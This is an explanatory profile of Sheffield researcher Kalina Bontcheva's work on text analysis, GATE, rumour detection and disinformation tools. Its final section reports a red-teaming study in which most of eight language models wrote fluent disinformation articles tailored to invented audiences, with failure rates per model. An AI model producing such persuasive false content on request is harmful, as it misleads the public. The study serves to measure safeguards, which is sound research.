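# Kalina Bontcheva: career in text analysis and research on disinformation

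## Who is Kalina Bontcheva, and how did the career at Sheffield develop?

Kalina Bontcheva is a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield who works on natural language processing (NLP), the use of computers to analyse or produce human language. Bontcheva has been at Sheffield since 1999 and at first worked mostly on general tools for text analysis, especially the open-source software GATE (General Architecture for Text Engineering). Since about 2014, Bontcheva has worked mainly on false and abusive content on social media.

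As of May 2026, the University of Sheffield's *Professor Kalina Bontcheva* page lists Bontcheva as Professor of Text Analysis in the School of Computer Science, with a second affiliation to the university's Centre for Freedom of the Media (CFOM). The first research interest on the page is the detection of AI-generated misinformation. Misinformation is false content in general, while disinformation is false content that somebody spreads on purpose. That intention is rarely clear from the text of a post alone, and descriptions of Bontcheva's work do not always distinguish between the two terms. Bontcheva led PHEME, a European project on online rumours. The university says the project dealt with "disinformation", while CFOM's undated biography, also titled *Professor Kalina Bontcheva*, says "misinformation".

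### Writing text for a particular reader

Bontcheva's oldest papers in the University of Sheffield's publication list, from the mid-1990s, are about generating text rather than analysing it. Several describe DB-MAT, a system for machine-aided translation. A translator of technical documents may know both languages well but have little knowledge of the subject. DB-MAT stored facts about the subject in a form a computer could process, and when the translator asked about a term, it assembled the relevant facts into a short explanation.

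That form was the conceptual graph, a notation in which nodes stand for concepts and labelled links stand for the relations between them. For example, "A tank contains oil" becomes a node for the tank, a node for the oil and a link for containment. The graph does not depend on the grammar of any one language, so a program can use it to produce explanations in several languages. Bontcheva wrote an early paper on this.

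For the doctorate, Bontcheva also studied how to adapt generated text to its reader. The Sheffield PhD thesis, *Generating adaptive hypertext* (2001), is related to the work on HYLITE+, a program that wrote encyclopaedia-style web pages about technical terms and tailored them to different people. Hypertext is text with links, and it is adaptive when the content and links change to suit the reader.

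HYLITE+ kept a model of each user, which recorded the concepts that the user probably knew. For a newcomer, it filled in the model from stereotypes based on what the person had disclosed at registration, and treated the person as a novice if they had disclosed nothing. Suppose a novice asks about schooners. The program selects the relevant facts, checks their concepts against the model, and finds that "fore-and-aft rigging" is unfamiliar, so it writes that a schooner is a sailing ship with two or more masts and fore-and-aft rigging (sails set along the length of the hull). A reader who has just come from a page about rigging gets the same sentence without the explanation in brackets. The program updates the model after each page, so explanations should get shorter as the reader learns.

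Putting a definition in brackets, as in that example, posed an engineering problem. Whether the definition fits neatly depends on length and layout, but programs that generated web pages on demand usually settled these last. For speed, they worked as a pipeline in which one module chose the content and later ones worded and formatted it, with no way to send queries back to earlier modules. In 2001, Bontcheva and Yorick Wilks, a senior figure in Sheffield's language research, presented a solution that allowed feedback between modules in HYLITE+. For the system's user model, Bontcheva reused VIEWGEN, a general framework that Wilks had developed with Afzal Ballim for representing what one agent believes about another's beliefs.

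Users could also inspect and change how the program adapted to them. Bontcheva's evaluation of how people read the resulting pages won the Best Student Paper Award at a 2002 conference on adaptive hypertext, according to GATE's *Natural Language Generation*, a project page from about 2004. On the same page, the Sheffield researchers explained that they expected such systems to matter because websites were starting to build pages from databases on request, and advertising cookies were collecting browsing histories that could supply data for a user model. They added that companies and the police might use the same histories for marketing, credit checks or investigations.

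After the thesis, Bontcheva applied the work on text generation to medicine. In the MIAKT project, Bontcheva and Wilks generated readable summaries from an ontology, which is a formal description of the concepts in a field and the relations among them. They tested the method on reports about breast cancer patients. The group planned to continue this work in SEKT, a European project on knowledge management, but by then most of Bontcheva's publications were about the opposite task, extracting structured facts from text.

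### GATE, step by step

Work on GATE began before Bontcheva arrived. Hamish Cunningham, who came to Sheffield in 1995, wrote a doctoral thesis on software architecture for language processing and published an early account of such infrastructure in 1997 with Wilks and two other colleagues. Valentin Tablan started at Sheffield in 1999, the same year as Bontcheva, and Diana Maynard in 2000, according to the staff list in *Truth and trust*, a case study that the University of Sheffield submitted to the UK's 2021 research assessment. Cunningham, Maynard, Bontcheva and Tablan then wrote the paper that presented GATE at the 2002 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main conference in the field.

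GATE was mainly used for information extraction, which means finding names, places, dates and relations in text and recording them as structured data. The Sheffield method was "shallow", meaning that it matched patterns in the text without trying to work out the full grammar or meaning of each sentence. The standard set of components, ANNIE, handles a sentence such as "Jordan Smith joined Siemens in Munich." roughly as follows.

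1. A tokeniser splits the sentence into seven tokens, six words and a full stop, and notes which words begin with a capital letter.
2. A lookup component compares the words with lists of names. It finds Munich among the cities and Siemens among the companies. It finds Jordan twice, among the countries and among the first names.
3. A part-of-speech tagger marks "joined" as a past-tense verb, "in" as a preposition and "Smith" as a proper noun.
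4. Pattern rules combine these clues. One rule might state that a known first name followed by a capitalised proper noun is a person. "Jordan Smith" fits, and the reading of Jordan as a country drops out.
5. GATE records the results as annotations, which are labels on pieces of text. Each one has a type, a start and an end.

| Text | Character positions | Annotation |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan Smith | 0–12 | Person |
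| Siemens | 20–27 | Organization |
| Munich | 31–37 | Location |

The annotations are stored separately from the text, which stays unchanged, so another component can use them as input. A rule that matches a person, the word "joined" and an organisation would turn this sentence into a record of who works where. An architecture is also practical because a research group that wants a better tagger, or rules for another language, can replace one component and keep the rest.

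The 2002 paper is best treated as joint work, because its list of four authors does not show who built what. Bontcheva's own part is easier to see in the papers with Bontcheva as first author. GATE's guide to citing its tools lists three of these: a 2004 paper on the software's ontology features and two 2013 papers, one on TwitIE and one on Teamware.

TwitIE is the version of ANNIE for social media. Someone on Twitter might write "jordan smith joined siemens lol", and a rule that relies on capitals would miss the person's name. The name lists similarly miss misspelled or abbreviated names, and the part-of-speech tagger is less reliable on tweets because it was trained on edited prose. Bontcheva and colleagues addressed these problems separately in papers from 2013 to 2015, which covered the effect of noisy text on accuracy, part-of-speech tagging for tweets and restoring lost capitals. TwitIE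 packaged components of this kind so that others could run them on short posts.

Tweets also carry information that newspaper text lacks, such as hashtags, mentions, likes and location data. In its case study, the University of Sheffield compares using this information to Google's use of links between web pages to rank search results. The comparison is generous, since links transformed web search and the case study reports no comparable effect for hashtags. But it shows what was new in the social-media work, which used the connections around a post as well as its wording.

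All of these components need examples that people have annotated by hand, both to train the software and to measure its errors. Annotation is slow, and annotators often disagree. Teamware let a manager divide documents among a team over the web and compare the results. In 2014, Bontcheva and colleagues built a GATE plugin for crowdsourcing, in which many strangers each do a small part of the work. They published guidelines on good practice alongside it.

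*GATE Teamware 2* (Wilby, Karmakharm, Roberts and colleagues, 2023, with Bontcheva as last author) describes a complete rebuild of the software. The new version is for classifying whole documents, which it presents in random order by default to reduce bias. A project can train its annotators on the guidelines and test them before letting them work alone. These features matter for the later research on rumours, where annotators must judge, for example, whether a tweet supports a claim or only comments on it.

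Tablan, who stayed until 2014, continued to work with Bontcheva and Cunningham, including on Mímir, a search engine for annotations as well as words, and on a service for running GATE on rented computers. Maynard, Bontcheva and Isabelle Augenstein wrote the textbook *Natural Language Processing for the Semantic Web*, and Maynard became a regular partner in the social-media studies. Bontcheva, John Tait and Robert Gaizauskas wrote Wilks's obituary, published in the journal *Computational Linguistics* in 2023.

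### Grants, a fellowship and a chair

In 2006 Bontcheva began to win European projects as principal investigator, the person responsible for a grant at the university. The University of Sheffield publishes the projects' dates and funding amounts, and five from the following decade show the direction of Bontcheva's research.

| Project | Dates | Award to Sheffield | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAO | March 2006 – February 2009 | £581,515 | Moving older software to ontologies |
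| MUSING | April 2006 – April 2010 | £776,082 | Business intelligence |
| ServiceFinder | January 2008 – December 2009 | £206,407 | Finding web services automatically |
| TrendMiner | November 2011 – October 2014 | £400,991 | Trends in live media streams, across languages |
| DecarboNet | October 2013 – September 2016 | £253,753 | Public awareness of climate change |

The first three dealt with the documents and software of organisations. MUSING, for instance, led to a 2007 paper on using an ontology to guide information extraction for business. TrendMiner instead dealt with text that arrives continuously and in several languages. GATE's *TrendMiner* page lists Bontcheva as principal investigator and the machine-learning researcher Trevor Cohn as co-investigator. The climate work produced a toolkit for analysing tweets. When PHEME started, in the same month as DecarboNet by the university's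 dates, Bontcheva's team already had many of the tools for processing tweets in bulk.

Between the two groups of projects, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British public funder, gave Bontcheva a personal Career Acceleration Fellowship worth £591,754, as Times Higher Education's *Grant Winners* (2010) reported that August. It was one of 46 fellowships under a £38 million scheme for people the council thought capable of leading their fields internationally. The project was on "personalised, abstractive summarisation of consumer-generated media", meaning posts by ordinary users. An abstractive summary puts the content into new sentences instead of copying out the most important existing ones, as a simpler program would.

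Some biographies put the fellowship five years too late. Data Science Summer School's *Speaker Details* (2019), for example, has Bontcheva working on it "from October 2015", which is probably a slip for October 2010. The fellowship was awarded in August 2010, and the University of Sheffield dates the grant with the same project title from October 2010 to May 2018. The sums also match to within a pound, and REF 2021's *Impact case study database* lists the original figure under grant number EP/I004327/1.

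The fellowship brought the thesis and the newer work together. In February 2011 Bontcheva (2011), in *2 PhD studentships at the Natural Language Processing Group, University of Sheffield*, advertised two doctoral places, one on personalised summary generation and one on machine learning for user modelling and summaries. The question was still what a particular reader needs to be told, but the source material was now large numbers of social media posts instead of a structured ontology. Research experience with Facebook and Twitter was desirable but not strictly necessary.

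That advertisement refers to "Dr Kalina Bontcheva", while the 2019 summer school programme listed a Professor Bontcheva, so the promotion to professor came at some point in the eight years between. By May 2026 the university credited Bontcheva with 17 grants as principal investigator since 2006, seven of them as the sole investigator, worth more than £8.8 million to the team. European programmes and British research councils supplied much of the money, and Google contributed through a Faculty Award and a Digital News Grant.

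### Roles, honours and the move to large language models

Short biographies of Bontcheva stay in circulation for years, and several of the roles they list have lapsed or are unconfirmed. EU DisinfoLab, a European organisation that studies disinformation, introduced Bontcheva at a webinar on generative AI as the leader of Sheffield's NLP group and a visiting Senior Researcher at the Big Data and Smart Society Institute in Bulgaria. The notice gives the webinar's date as 27 June, without a year. The University of Sheffield's own page lists Bontcheva as a member of the group, not its head, and does not mention the Bulgarian post. The university's undated page *Dr Diana Maynard* lists Maynard as the group's deputy head. Bontcheva may well have led the group at the time of the webinar, but neither role can safely be described as current. The Bulgarian institute is also known as GATE, but it is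 separate from the Sheffield software of the same name.

The government appointment is better documented. The University of Sheffield's undated news item *Professor in Text Analytics Awarded Membership to DCMS College of Experts* announced Bontcheva's three-year term on a panel of 49 specialists who advised the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. The department lost responsibility for digital policy in February 2023, so the appointment very likely came before then and the original term has ended. The university also names Bontcheva as scientific director of veraAI, a European project on detecting disinformation. An older undated profile, European Science-Media Hub's *Kalina Bontcheva*, lists the same role at veraAI's predecessor, WeVerify, and a seat on the steering board of the European Language Grid, a shared platform for language software.

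The university's publication list includes two papers, from 2019 and 2022, on eTranslation, the European Commission's machine translation service, that almost certainly belong to a different researcher, Katina Bontcheva. Kalina Bontcheva's author page in the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive of papers, has a note warning of the similar name, and it does not list the 2022 paper.

Since 2023 Bontcheva's group has moved much of its work to large language models, AI systems trained on very large amounts of text that can write and classify text. In an early study, *Navigating Prompt Complexity for Zero-Shot Classification*, Mu, Wu, Thorne and colleagues (2024), including Bontcheva, tested ChatGPT and the open model OpenAssistant on six social-science classification tasks. The models received instructions but no worked examples. Neither matched smaller models trained for the specific task,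 and changing the wording of the instructions could move the scores by more than ten per cent. Both were early systems, so these results don't show how the models of late 2026 would perform.

A year later the group had more success by dividing the task. Iknoor Singh, Carolina Scarton and Bontcheva entered a 2025 competition to identify the narratives in news articles. Their system used a language model to determine first whether an article was about the war in Ukraine or climate change, then which main narratives it contained, and then which sub-narratives. It came first of 28 teams on the English test. The design somewhat resembles GATE, since each stage narrows the choices for the next, but it uses instructions in plain English instead of hand-written pattern rules.

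Bontcheva's newest large grant as principal investigator is for a study of disinformation generated by language models, in several languages and formats. EPSRC is paying £552,355 for the work, which runs from December 2025 to November 2028. A smaller grant from the National Institute for Health and Care Research, which began in October 2025, funds a chatbot for young people with inflammatory bowel disease who are moving to adult care. Like HYLITE+ in 2001, the chatbot has to fit its explanations to the person reading them.

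## How did Bontcheva's team study rumours and political abuse on Twitter?

Bontcheva's work on online rumours began with PHEME, which Bontcheva conceived and led. In this research, a rumour is a claim that circulates before anyone has established whether it is true. PHEME set out to build software that would find rumours on social media as they spread and estimate whether they were true, false or still unverified. Pheme was the Greek goddess of fame and rumour, and Bontcheva used "pheme" as a new word for a meme that comes with information about its truthfulness.

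PHEME ran from January 2014 to March 2017, according to the European Commission's CORDIS record, *Computing Veracity Across Media, Languages, and Social Networks*. It cost about €4.27 million, of which the EU paid €2.92 million. The start date in the University of Sheffield's grant list is three months earlier.

PHEME had nine partners in seven countries, with Sheffield as coordinator. Its *Consortium* page shows how they divided the work. For example, the companies Ontotext and ATOS handled large volumes of data, and MODUL University Vienna worked on visualisation. King's College London tested the methods in healthcare, while the Swiss news site swissinfo.ch and iHub, a company in Nairobi, tested them in journalism. At Warwick, Rob Procter, Maria Liakata and Arkaitz Zubiaga studied how people discuss rumours and developed methods and data with Bontcheva and Leon Derczynski at Sheffield.

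### From a stream of posts to an estimate

An invented example shows how the method works. After a storm, someone tweets that the road bridge in Northford has collapsed. A few minutes later another user tweets "bridge gone #northford". Twelve people reply to the first tweet.

The software first has to work out that the two tweets concern the same story. *Evaluation report* (Derczynski, Lukasik and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that compares each new post with the existing groups of posts. It looks for shared hashtags, names, places, links and events, and checks how recently each group gained a post. The new post joins the best match, or starts a new group if nothing matches well enough. The Northford tweets have few words in common, but they share a place and an event and are minutes apart, so they should be grouped together. The program assigns each post on arrival and never revises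 the decision. To keep up with the stream, it discards old or inactive groups once it reaches a set limit.

Next, the software classifies the story as a rumour or not. An earlier method by other researchers searched the replies for phrases such as "is this true?", which misses rumours that nobody questions. Aker, Lukasik and colleagues (2016), in *Algorithms for Detecting Misinformation and Disinformation*, instead used a classifier that considers earlier tweets about the same event. This context improved performance by more than 40%.

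The third step is to classify the stance of each reply, meaning whether it supports, denies, questions or merely comments on the rumour.

| Invented reply | Stance |
|---|---|
| "I can see it from here, half of it is in the river" | Support |
| "Drove over it five minutes ago, it's fine" | Deny |
| "That photo is from the 2009 flood" | Deny |
| "Has the council confirmed this?" | Query |
| Eight others, such as "Stay safe everyone" | Comment |

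A tweet's stance often depends on the conversation around it. Someone who answers "Absolutely!" to the reply about the old photo is denying the rumour, even though the word alone looks like support. Aker and colleagues found that using the conversation improved the results substantially, but Twitter made it difficult to collect complete conversations while they were still in progress.

Finally, a model trained on past rumours with known outcomes estimates whether a rumour is true. For Northford, its input would include the shares of replies that support the rumour (one in twelve), deny it (two in twelve) and query it (one in twelve). Bontcheva has said that the team also used the source's past reliability, how fast the rumour spread and who retweeted it. Denials outnumber support here, so the model would probably rate the rumour as more likely false than true. But four informative replies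 are weak evidence, and a statement from the council would be much stronger evidence.

PHEME built these methods into a dashboard for journalists, and Sheffield released the stance and veracity components as plugins for GATE. In CORDIS's *A step closer in tackling online rumours and fake news*, Bontcheva said the tools were meant to assist journalists, not replace them. Some news organisations were then trying them out. But the dashboard was still a prototype, and PHEME's final evaluation (2017) ended by considering what it would need to become a working newsroom tool.

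### RumourEval and the problem with accuracy

The PHEME researchers also used their data to set up RumourEval, a shared task in which teams from around the world tested their systems on the same rumours. Derczynski, Bontcheva and colleagues (2017) describe the first round in *SemEval-2017 Task 8*. Journalists on the team picked out the rumours and established which were true, and crowd workers labelled the stance of the replies. The training data covered eight news events, including the Charlie Hebdo shooting and the Germanwings crash. Of the 28 test conversations, eight were about two new events and the rest were about events in the training data.

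Genevieve Gorrell at Sheffield was the first author of *RumourEval 2019*, the paper on the second round. Gorrell, Kochkina and colleagues (2019) added discussions from Reddit and tweets about natural disasters, and the number of entries rose from 13 to 22. They also replaced accuracy, the share of correct answers, with macro-F1, which averages the scores for each class equally, however rare the class is. Each score combines precision and recall. For denials, precision is the share of posts labelled as denials that really are denials, and recall is the share of real denials that the system found.

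| | 2017 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Rumours for training | 297 | 365 |
| Rumours for testing | 28 | 81 |
| Measure | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
| Best stance score | 0.784 | 0.619 |
| Stance score for always giving the commonest answer | 0.741 | 0.223 |
| Best veracity score | 0.536 | 0.577 |
| Veracity score for the commonest-answer baseline | 0.571 | 0.224 |

The two columns are not directly comparable because the measure changed. In 2017 no team beat the simple baseline on veracity, although the best team fell short by just one of the 28 test rumours. In 2019 eventAI did far better than the other teams. The runner-up scored 0.286, below both of the more advanced baselines the organisers had supplied.

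People also found stance hard to judge. In 2017 the crowd workers agreed on only 62% of the replies, so some of the systems' "errors" were probably on replies that people would also disagree about.

The bigger problem with the 2017 stance scores was the large number of comments. Two systems could each label eight of the twelve Northford replies correctly, an accuracy of 67%. One might call everything a comment. The other might find the supporting reply, both denials and the query, but mislabel four of the comments as queries. Only the second would have found anything that could help establish whether the bridge is standing.

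In *Measuring What Counts*, Scarton, Silva and Bontcheva (2020) showed that the winner of the 2017 stance task, a system called Turing, had misclassified every denial. Ranking the systems by macro-F1 would not have fully solved the problem, because first place would have gone to a system that recognised about 1% of the denials.

One of the measures they recommended instead is the geometric mean of recall. It is calculated by multiplying the recall for the four classes and taking the fourth root, so a system that misses one class completely scores zero. On the Northford replies, the system that always answers "comment" scores 0, and the other scores the fourth root of 1 × 1 × 1 × 0.5, or about 0.84.

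By this measure, NileTMRG was the best system of 2017, although its accuracy of 0.709 was lower than a system would get by always answering "comment". The other recommended measure gives support and denial eight times the weight of comments. Scarton and colleagues chose those weights by hand and said more research was needed to find the best ones.

Later systems improved on the rare classes. In *Revisiting Rumour Stance Classification*, Li and Scarton (2020) used standard techniques for unbalanced data and outperformed every 2017 entry. The competition ended after 2019, according to *Rumour Evaluation with Very Large Language Models* (2024). Its rankings don't include any of the large language models of 2025 and 2026.

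### The figures given to Parliament

In December 2017, Bontcheva gave evidence to a House of Commons inquiry into fake news. The Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2017) records the figures:

- Software could judge the veracity of a rumour with about 85% to 90% accuracy.
- It could classify the stance of a post with about 80% accuracy.
- Accuracy fell by about 10% when the model met a rumour on a new topic.
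- As few as ten labelled examples from the new rumour brought it back to around 90%.

The stance figure is consistent with RumourEval, where the best system had reached 78% that year. That was only four percentage points above the 74% scored by always answering "comment".

The veracity figure is much harder to reconcile with a best score of 54%. Bontcheva said it applied only once the software had gathered the posts about a rumour, and that the judgement became more reliable as evidence built up. Most RumourEval teams judged veracity from the original tweet alone. This difference cannot fully explain the gap, because Aker and colleagues had reported around 90% using only features of the tweet itself.

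The tests also differed in other ways. RumourEval included rumours that nobody had been able to verify, and a system had to recognise these by reporting zero confidence. Some of its test rumours came from events missing from the training data. The test set was so small that each rumour was worth almost four percentage points. It is unclear how much each difference contributed.

Other descriptions of PHEME gave lower figures. CORDIS put accuracy at around 75% to 80%, without saying for which task. In March 2018, Bontcheva gave a figure of around 85% on the team's blog, in a post archived with the University of Sheffield's *Funded PhD Opportunity* (2018). She also warned that errors accumulate when one program depends on another. If the grouping and veracity programs are each right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, both are right only 81% of the time.

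### How well did the methods work on newer rumours?

Five years later, Bontcheva helped to show that a common way of testing these systems made them look better than they were. Researchers usually split a collection of posts at random into training and test sets, so some tweets about the Northford bridge would land in the training set and others in the test set. A model could then get the test tweets right by recognising the story, without learning anything that would help with a new rumour.

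*It's about Time* (Mu, Bontcheva and Aletras, 2023) compared random splits of the data with chronological ones, in which the model trains on older posts and is tested on newer ones. Nikolaos Aletras, a Sheffield colleague, also worked with Bontcheva on the follow-up study. The table gives macro-F1 scores, out of 100, for BERT, a 2018 language model that the team trained further on each dataset.

| Dataset | Random split | Chronological split |
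|---|---|---|
| Twitter 15 | 87.9 | 52.9 |
| Twitter 16 | 91.5 | 47.2 |
| PHEME | 84.8 | 73.7 |
| Weibo (Chinese) | 91.2 | 87.5 |

Each test had two possible answers, so the chronological scores on Twitter 15 and Twitter 16 were close to chance. Near-duplicate posts partly explain why scores were higher with a random split. On Twitter 15, 23% of test posts closely resembled a training post with a random split, compared with 2% with a chronological split. BERT correctly classified all the near-duplicates in the random split. The chronological split lowered scores much less on the two larger datasets, PHEME and Weibo.

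Those models used only the text of the original post. PHEME was based on the idea that replies and other context reveal more, so adding context might have improved the results. Mu, Song and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Examining the Limitations of Computational Rumor Detection Models Trained on Static Datasets*, with models that also used comments, user profiles or images. The paper was accepted for a 2024 conference.

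On Twitter 15, the best model used the network of replies. Its accuracy fell from 83.8% on a random split to 41.5% on later rumours, in a task with four possible answers where guessing scored 24%. On one Chinese dataset, the best model's accuracy fell only from 95.5% to 94.6%. When the researchers removed the original posts from the input, they found that the models had relied too heavily on those posts and made little use of the context.

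These results cast doubt on the figures given to Parliament but do not refute them. On the PHEME data, BERT's fall of 11 points is close to the 10% that Bontcheva had described, although the task there was to tell rumours from other posts, not true rumours from false ones. The falls were 35 points on Twitter 15 and 44 points on Twitter 16. The accuracy of 85% to 90% is therefore safest to read as applying to rumours similar to those the model had seen. The claim about ten labelled examples remains open, because the chronological tests gave the models no labelled posts from the newer period. The models in both studies are also much older and smaller than those of late 2026, which might do better or worse on new rumours.

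### The referendum and abuse of politicians

The team also used Twitter data to study British politics. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, commissioned a real-time analysis of the 2015 general election. The University of Sheffield lists two joint projects with the news site BuzzFeed UK, one on the 2016 referendum on EU membership and one on abuse of politicians during the 2017 general election.

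The referendum collection contained about 13 million tweets from the month before the vote. In autumn 2017, after Twitter had given the US Congress a list of accounts that it linked to Russia, the team searched the collection for tweets from those accounts. By tracing who had retweeted whom, the researchers and BuzzFeed found another 45 suspicious accounts, which Twitter then suspended. Together, these accounts had posted only 3,200 of the tweets. About 800 came from the 45 new accounts, which tweeted in German and so probably had little effect on British voters. The most successful message got 15 retweets.

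In April 2018, Bontcheva compared this activity with the attention two disputed campaign claims had received. The Leave campaign claimed that the EU cost the UK £350 million a week, and the Remain side claimed that leaving would cost each household £4,300 a year by 2030. The counts come from the University of Sheffield team's blog and include retweets and replies.

| Subject or source | Posts before the referendum |
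|---|---|
| The £350 million claim | 32,755 |
| The Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik | 7,103 |
| Suspended accounts linked to Russia | 3,200 |
| The £4,300 claim | 2,404 |

Bontcheva concluded that research on the referendum should look beyond Russia to the much wider range of misinformation, including false claims by politicians. The numbers support this research priority, but they are a rough measure of influence. They cover all posts that referred to a claim, probably including some that disputed it. The count for Russia-linked accounts covers only those that Twitter or the researchers had identified, and Bontcheva told the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee that the team did not know how Twitter had chosen its list. Tweets alone also could not show whether anyone had voted differently.

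The team also found 457 accounts that had posted more than 50 times a day, a possible sign of automation. The 361 that favoured Leave had posted about 1.05 million tweets, and the 39 that favoured Remain had posted about 156,000. Frequent posting does not prove that an account is fake, and some accounts used referendum hashtags only to advertise.

Russian accounts had more success outside the Brexit referendum. In late 2018, Twitter released over 9 million tweets from almost 4,000 accounts run by Russia's Internet Research Agency. The GATE team's *Brexit* (2019) page includes an analysis of these tweets, which found that accounts posing as politically active individuals got by far the most retweets. The most successful of them pretended to support Black Lives Matter. The low Russian activity in the referendum data is therefore weak evidence about other countries or campaigns.

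According to the same page, the team estimated the voting intentions of almost half a million accounts in the referendum data. With geographers and journalism researchers at Sheffield, it then compared what those users discussed with the coverage in local and national newspapers. Across the regions, Remain supporters discussed topics closer to those in the local press than Leave supporters did.

Abuse is a different problem from rumour because an abusive tweet may make no factual claim. In the 2017 project with BuzzFeed, the team analysed the abuse politicians received on Twitter during the election campaign. The group's later work on the subject includes a 2025 dataset on hostility towards MPs.

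## What have the later European projects built and found?

PHEME ended in 2017 with a prototype that newsrooms were still trying out. Two later European projects, WeVerify and veraAI (also written vera.ai), built tools that journalists now use in their web browsers. Bontcheva was scientific director of both but not the coordinator, the partner that manages an EU research grant and answers to the European Commission for it.

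WeVerify ran from December 2018 to November 2021 and cost about €2.93 million, of which the EU paid up to €2.5 million. Ontotext, a Bulgarian company that had also worked on PHEME, coordinated the project. According to slides from a talk by Bontcheva (2019), Ontotext's Milena Yankova-Doseva was project coordinator and Bontcheva was scientific director. The plans in CORDIS's *Digital solution to tackle online disinformation* included a public database of known fakes and a digital assistant for verification. WeVerify also built on the earlier InVID project's browser plugin, which had about 2,700 users at the time.

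veraAI continued the work with 14 partners and paid more attention to AI-generated images, audio and video. It started on 15 September 2022 and received a six-week extension, according to Spangenberg and Gentil (2025), in *Dissemination and Outreach Activities Report*, which took it to 31 October 2025. The coordinator was the Centre for Research and Technology Hellas (CERTH) in Greece, where Symeon Papadopoulos led the project. The EU, the British agency Innovate UK and the Swiss government all contributed money. CERTH's own share of the EU grant was €778,750, according to CORDIS's German-language entry for the project.

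The third project is the Bulgarian-Romanian Observatory of Digital Media (BROD), which detects and analyses disinformation circulating in the two countries. BROD is one of fifteen hubs of the European Digital Media Observatory, an EU-backed network of researchers and fact-checkers. The Bulgarian institute GATE coordinates the project, which had an EU budget of €1,498,393, according to Funky Citizens, a Romanian civic organisation. Bontcheva's exact role in BROD is unclear, because her visiting post was at GATE and not in the project.

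WeVerify and veraAI are over, but many of their tools are still available. In *Completing vera.ai*, the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle counts 23 tools and services that veraAI created or improved, most of them free to use. They include a Sheffield chatbot that explains AI-image detection results to journalists and collects their feedback. According to CORDIS's *Boosting societal resilience with trustworthy AI tools*, partners have kept supporting the tools since the project ended. BROD has a successor, BROD 2.0, which also covers Moldova, according to *BROD 2.0*, an undated page by ATC, one of the technology partners.

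The browser plugin has been the projects' most widely used tool. EU DisinfoLab reported 71,000 monthly users during WeVerify, and DW reported that more than 160,000 people were using it every week by early 2026.

### How a journalist checks one post

The plugin contains the Verification Assistant, which Milner, Foster and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification*. Bontcheva is the paper's last author, and Denis Teyssou of the news agency AFP is a co-author. AFP's Medialab develops many of the plugin's image and video tools, and Sheffield runs the server that connects the assistant to the language-processing programs.

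Suppose a journalist sees a post about the invented Northford bridge. The post has a photo of a broken bridge, a paragraph accusing the council of ignoring warnings, and a link to a website. The journalist pastes the post's address into the assistant, which extracts the text, image and link and sends them to several programs at once.

| What the assistant checks | What it returns | What the journalist must still decide |
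|---|---|---|
| Earlier fact-checks | Links to debunked claims and images that resemble the post | Whether the old fact-check covers this claim and this photo |
| The account and the linked website | A warning if either is on a list of unreliable sources, or a note if it appears in an earlier debunk | Whether this particular post is right, whatever the source's record |
| The photo | Suggested tools for reading its metadata, estimating its location and finding signs of editing or AI generation | Which tools to run, and whether the photo shows Northford after the storm |
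| The text | Scores and highlighted sentences for topic, genre, persuasion, subjectivity and machine-generated text | Whether the statements are true, which none of these scores measures |

One search of earlier fact-checks uses only the first 100 characters of the post, as if they were a headline, so a second search compares more of the text. For social media posts, the assistant looks up the individual account, because a rating for all of X would be useless. If the claim had come from a YouTube video, the assistant would also sort the top ten comments by stance, using the categories from the rumour research.

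For Northford, the image search might find the same photo in a fact-check about a flood in 2009. That would show the photo is old, but the bridge could still have collapsed. The assistant gives no overall verdict of true or false, and the journalist would have to phone the council or find someone near the bridge.

The image tools also make mistakes. In veraAI's evaluation report, Teyssou, Porcellini and colleagues (2025) document cases where the forensic tools raised false alarms on genuine AFP photographs, including one of the actor Gérard Depardieu in Marseille. A journalist who treated such a result as proof would reject a real picture.

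The text classifiers vary greatly in accuracy. Bontcheva and Sheffield's group, including Carolina Scarton, Xingyi Song and João Leite, developed the ones for topic, genre and persuasion. Milner and colleagues report these F1 scores.

| Classifier | F1 score, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Persuasion techniques (23 types) | 24 |
| Genre (reporting, opinion or satire) | 49 |
| Topic (which angles an article takes) | 60 |
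| Subjectivity | 74 in German, 78 in English, 87 in Turkish |
| Machine-generated text | 85 |

The scores come from different tests, and 23 persuasion techniques are harder to tell apart than three genres. Even so, a score of 24 is too low to treat a highlighted "persuasion technique" as more than a reason to reread the sentence. The score for machine-generated text comes from a benchmark published in 2023, so the detector may do much worse on text from the models of late 2026.

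The plugin's user numbers are a poor guide to how much people use the assistant. In 2025 the assistant's page received 18,106 requests, about 50 a day, although the number was growing. The assistant failed to extract the content in about 31% of cases, apparently in part because users submitted faulty addresses or pages it could not access. Milner and colleagues name content extraction as their main engineering problem, since social media and news sites often change their layout and limit access.

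They also surveyed 72 people at a 2025 conference of fact-checkers. About 61% used the tool often or very often, and overall satisfaction with the assistant was 3.56 out of 5. The respondents included staff of AFP and Deutsche Welle, two of the partners that developed the tools, so the sample may have been biased in the tools' favour. The survey did not test whether the assistant helped users verify posts faster or more accurately.

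### Do language models refuse to write disinformation?

veraAI also helped to fund research on how well large language models resist misuse. Leite, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *A Multilingual, Large-Scale Study of the Interplay between LLM Safeguards, Personalisation*, tested whether models would write articles supporting false stories, and whether asking them to tailor the articles to a particular audience made a difference. Scarton and Bontcheva were the senior authors, and BROD supported one of the other researchers.

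The team used 324 false narratives and 150 invented reader profiles, each combining a country, a generation and a political position. Eight models produced about 1.6 million texts in English, Russian, Portuguese and Hindi. The researchers counted a safeguard as failed if the model wrote a fluent article without refusing or adding a warning.

| Model | Failures for a general audience | Failures for a specified audience |
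|---|---|---|
| Grok-2 | 98.0% | 98.8% |
| Vicuna 1.5 (7B) | 89.6% | 93.7% |
| Mistral Nemo | 87.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 86.6% | 93.8% |
| GPT-4o | 83.9% | 87.7% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 76.1% | 74.7% |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 53.5% | 63.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 52.4% | 53.3% |

Across all the models, the failure rate rose from 78% to 82% when the request specified an audience. Llama was an exception, although the paper's abstract describes an increase for every model. Most of the safeguards failed even without tailoring, which matters more than the rise. The percentages exclude texts that were cut off or in the wrong language. Vicuna often produced such texts, and including them lowers its failure rate for a specified audience from 94% to about 66%.

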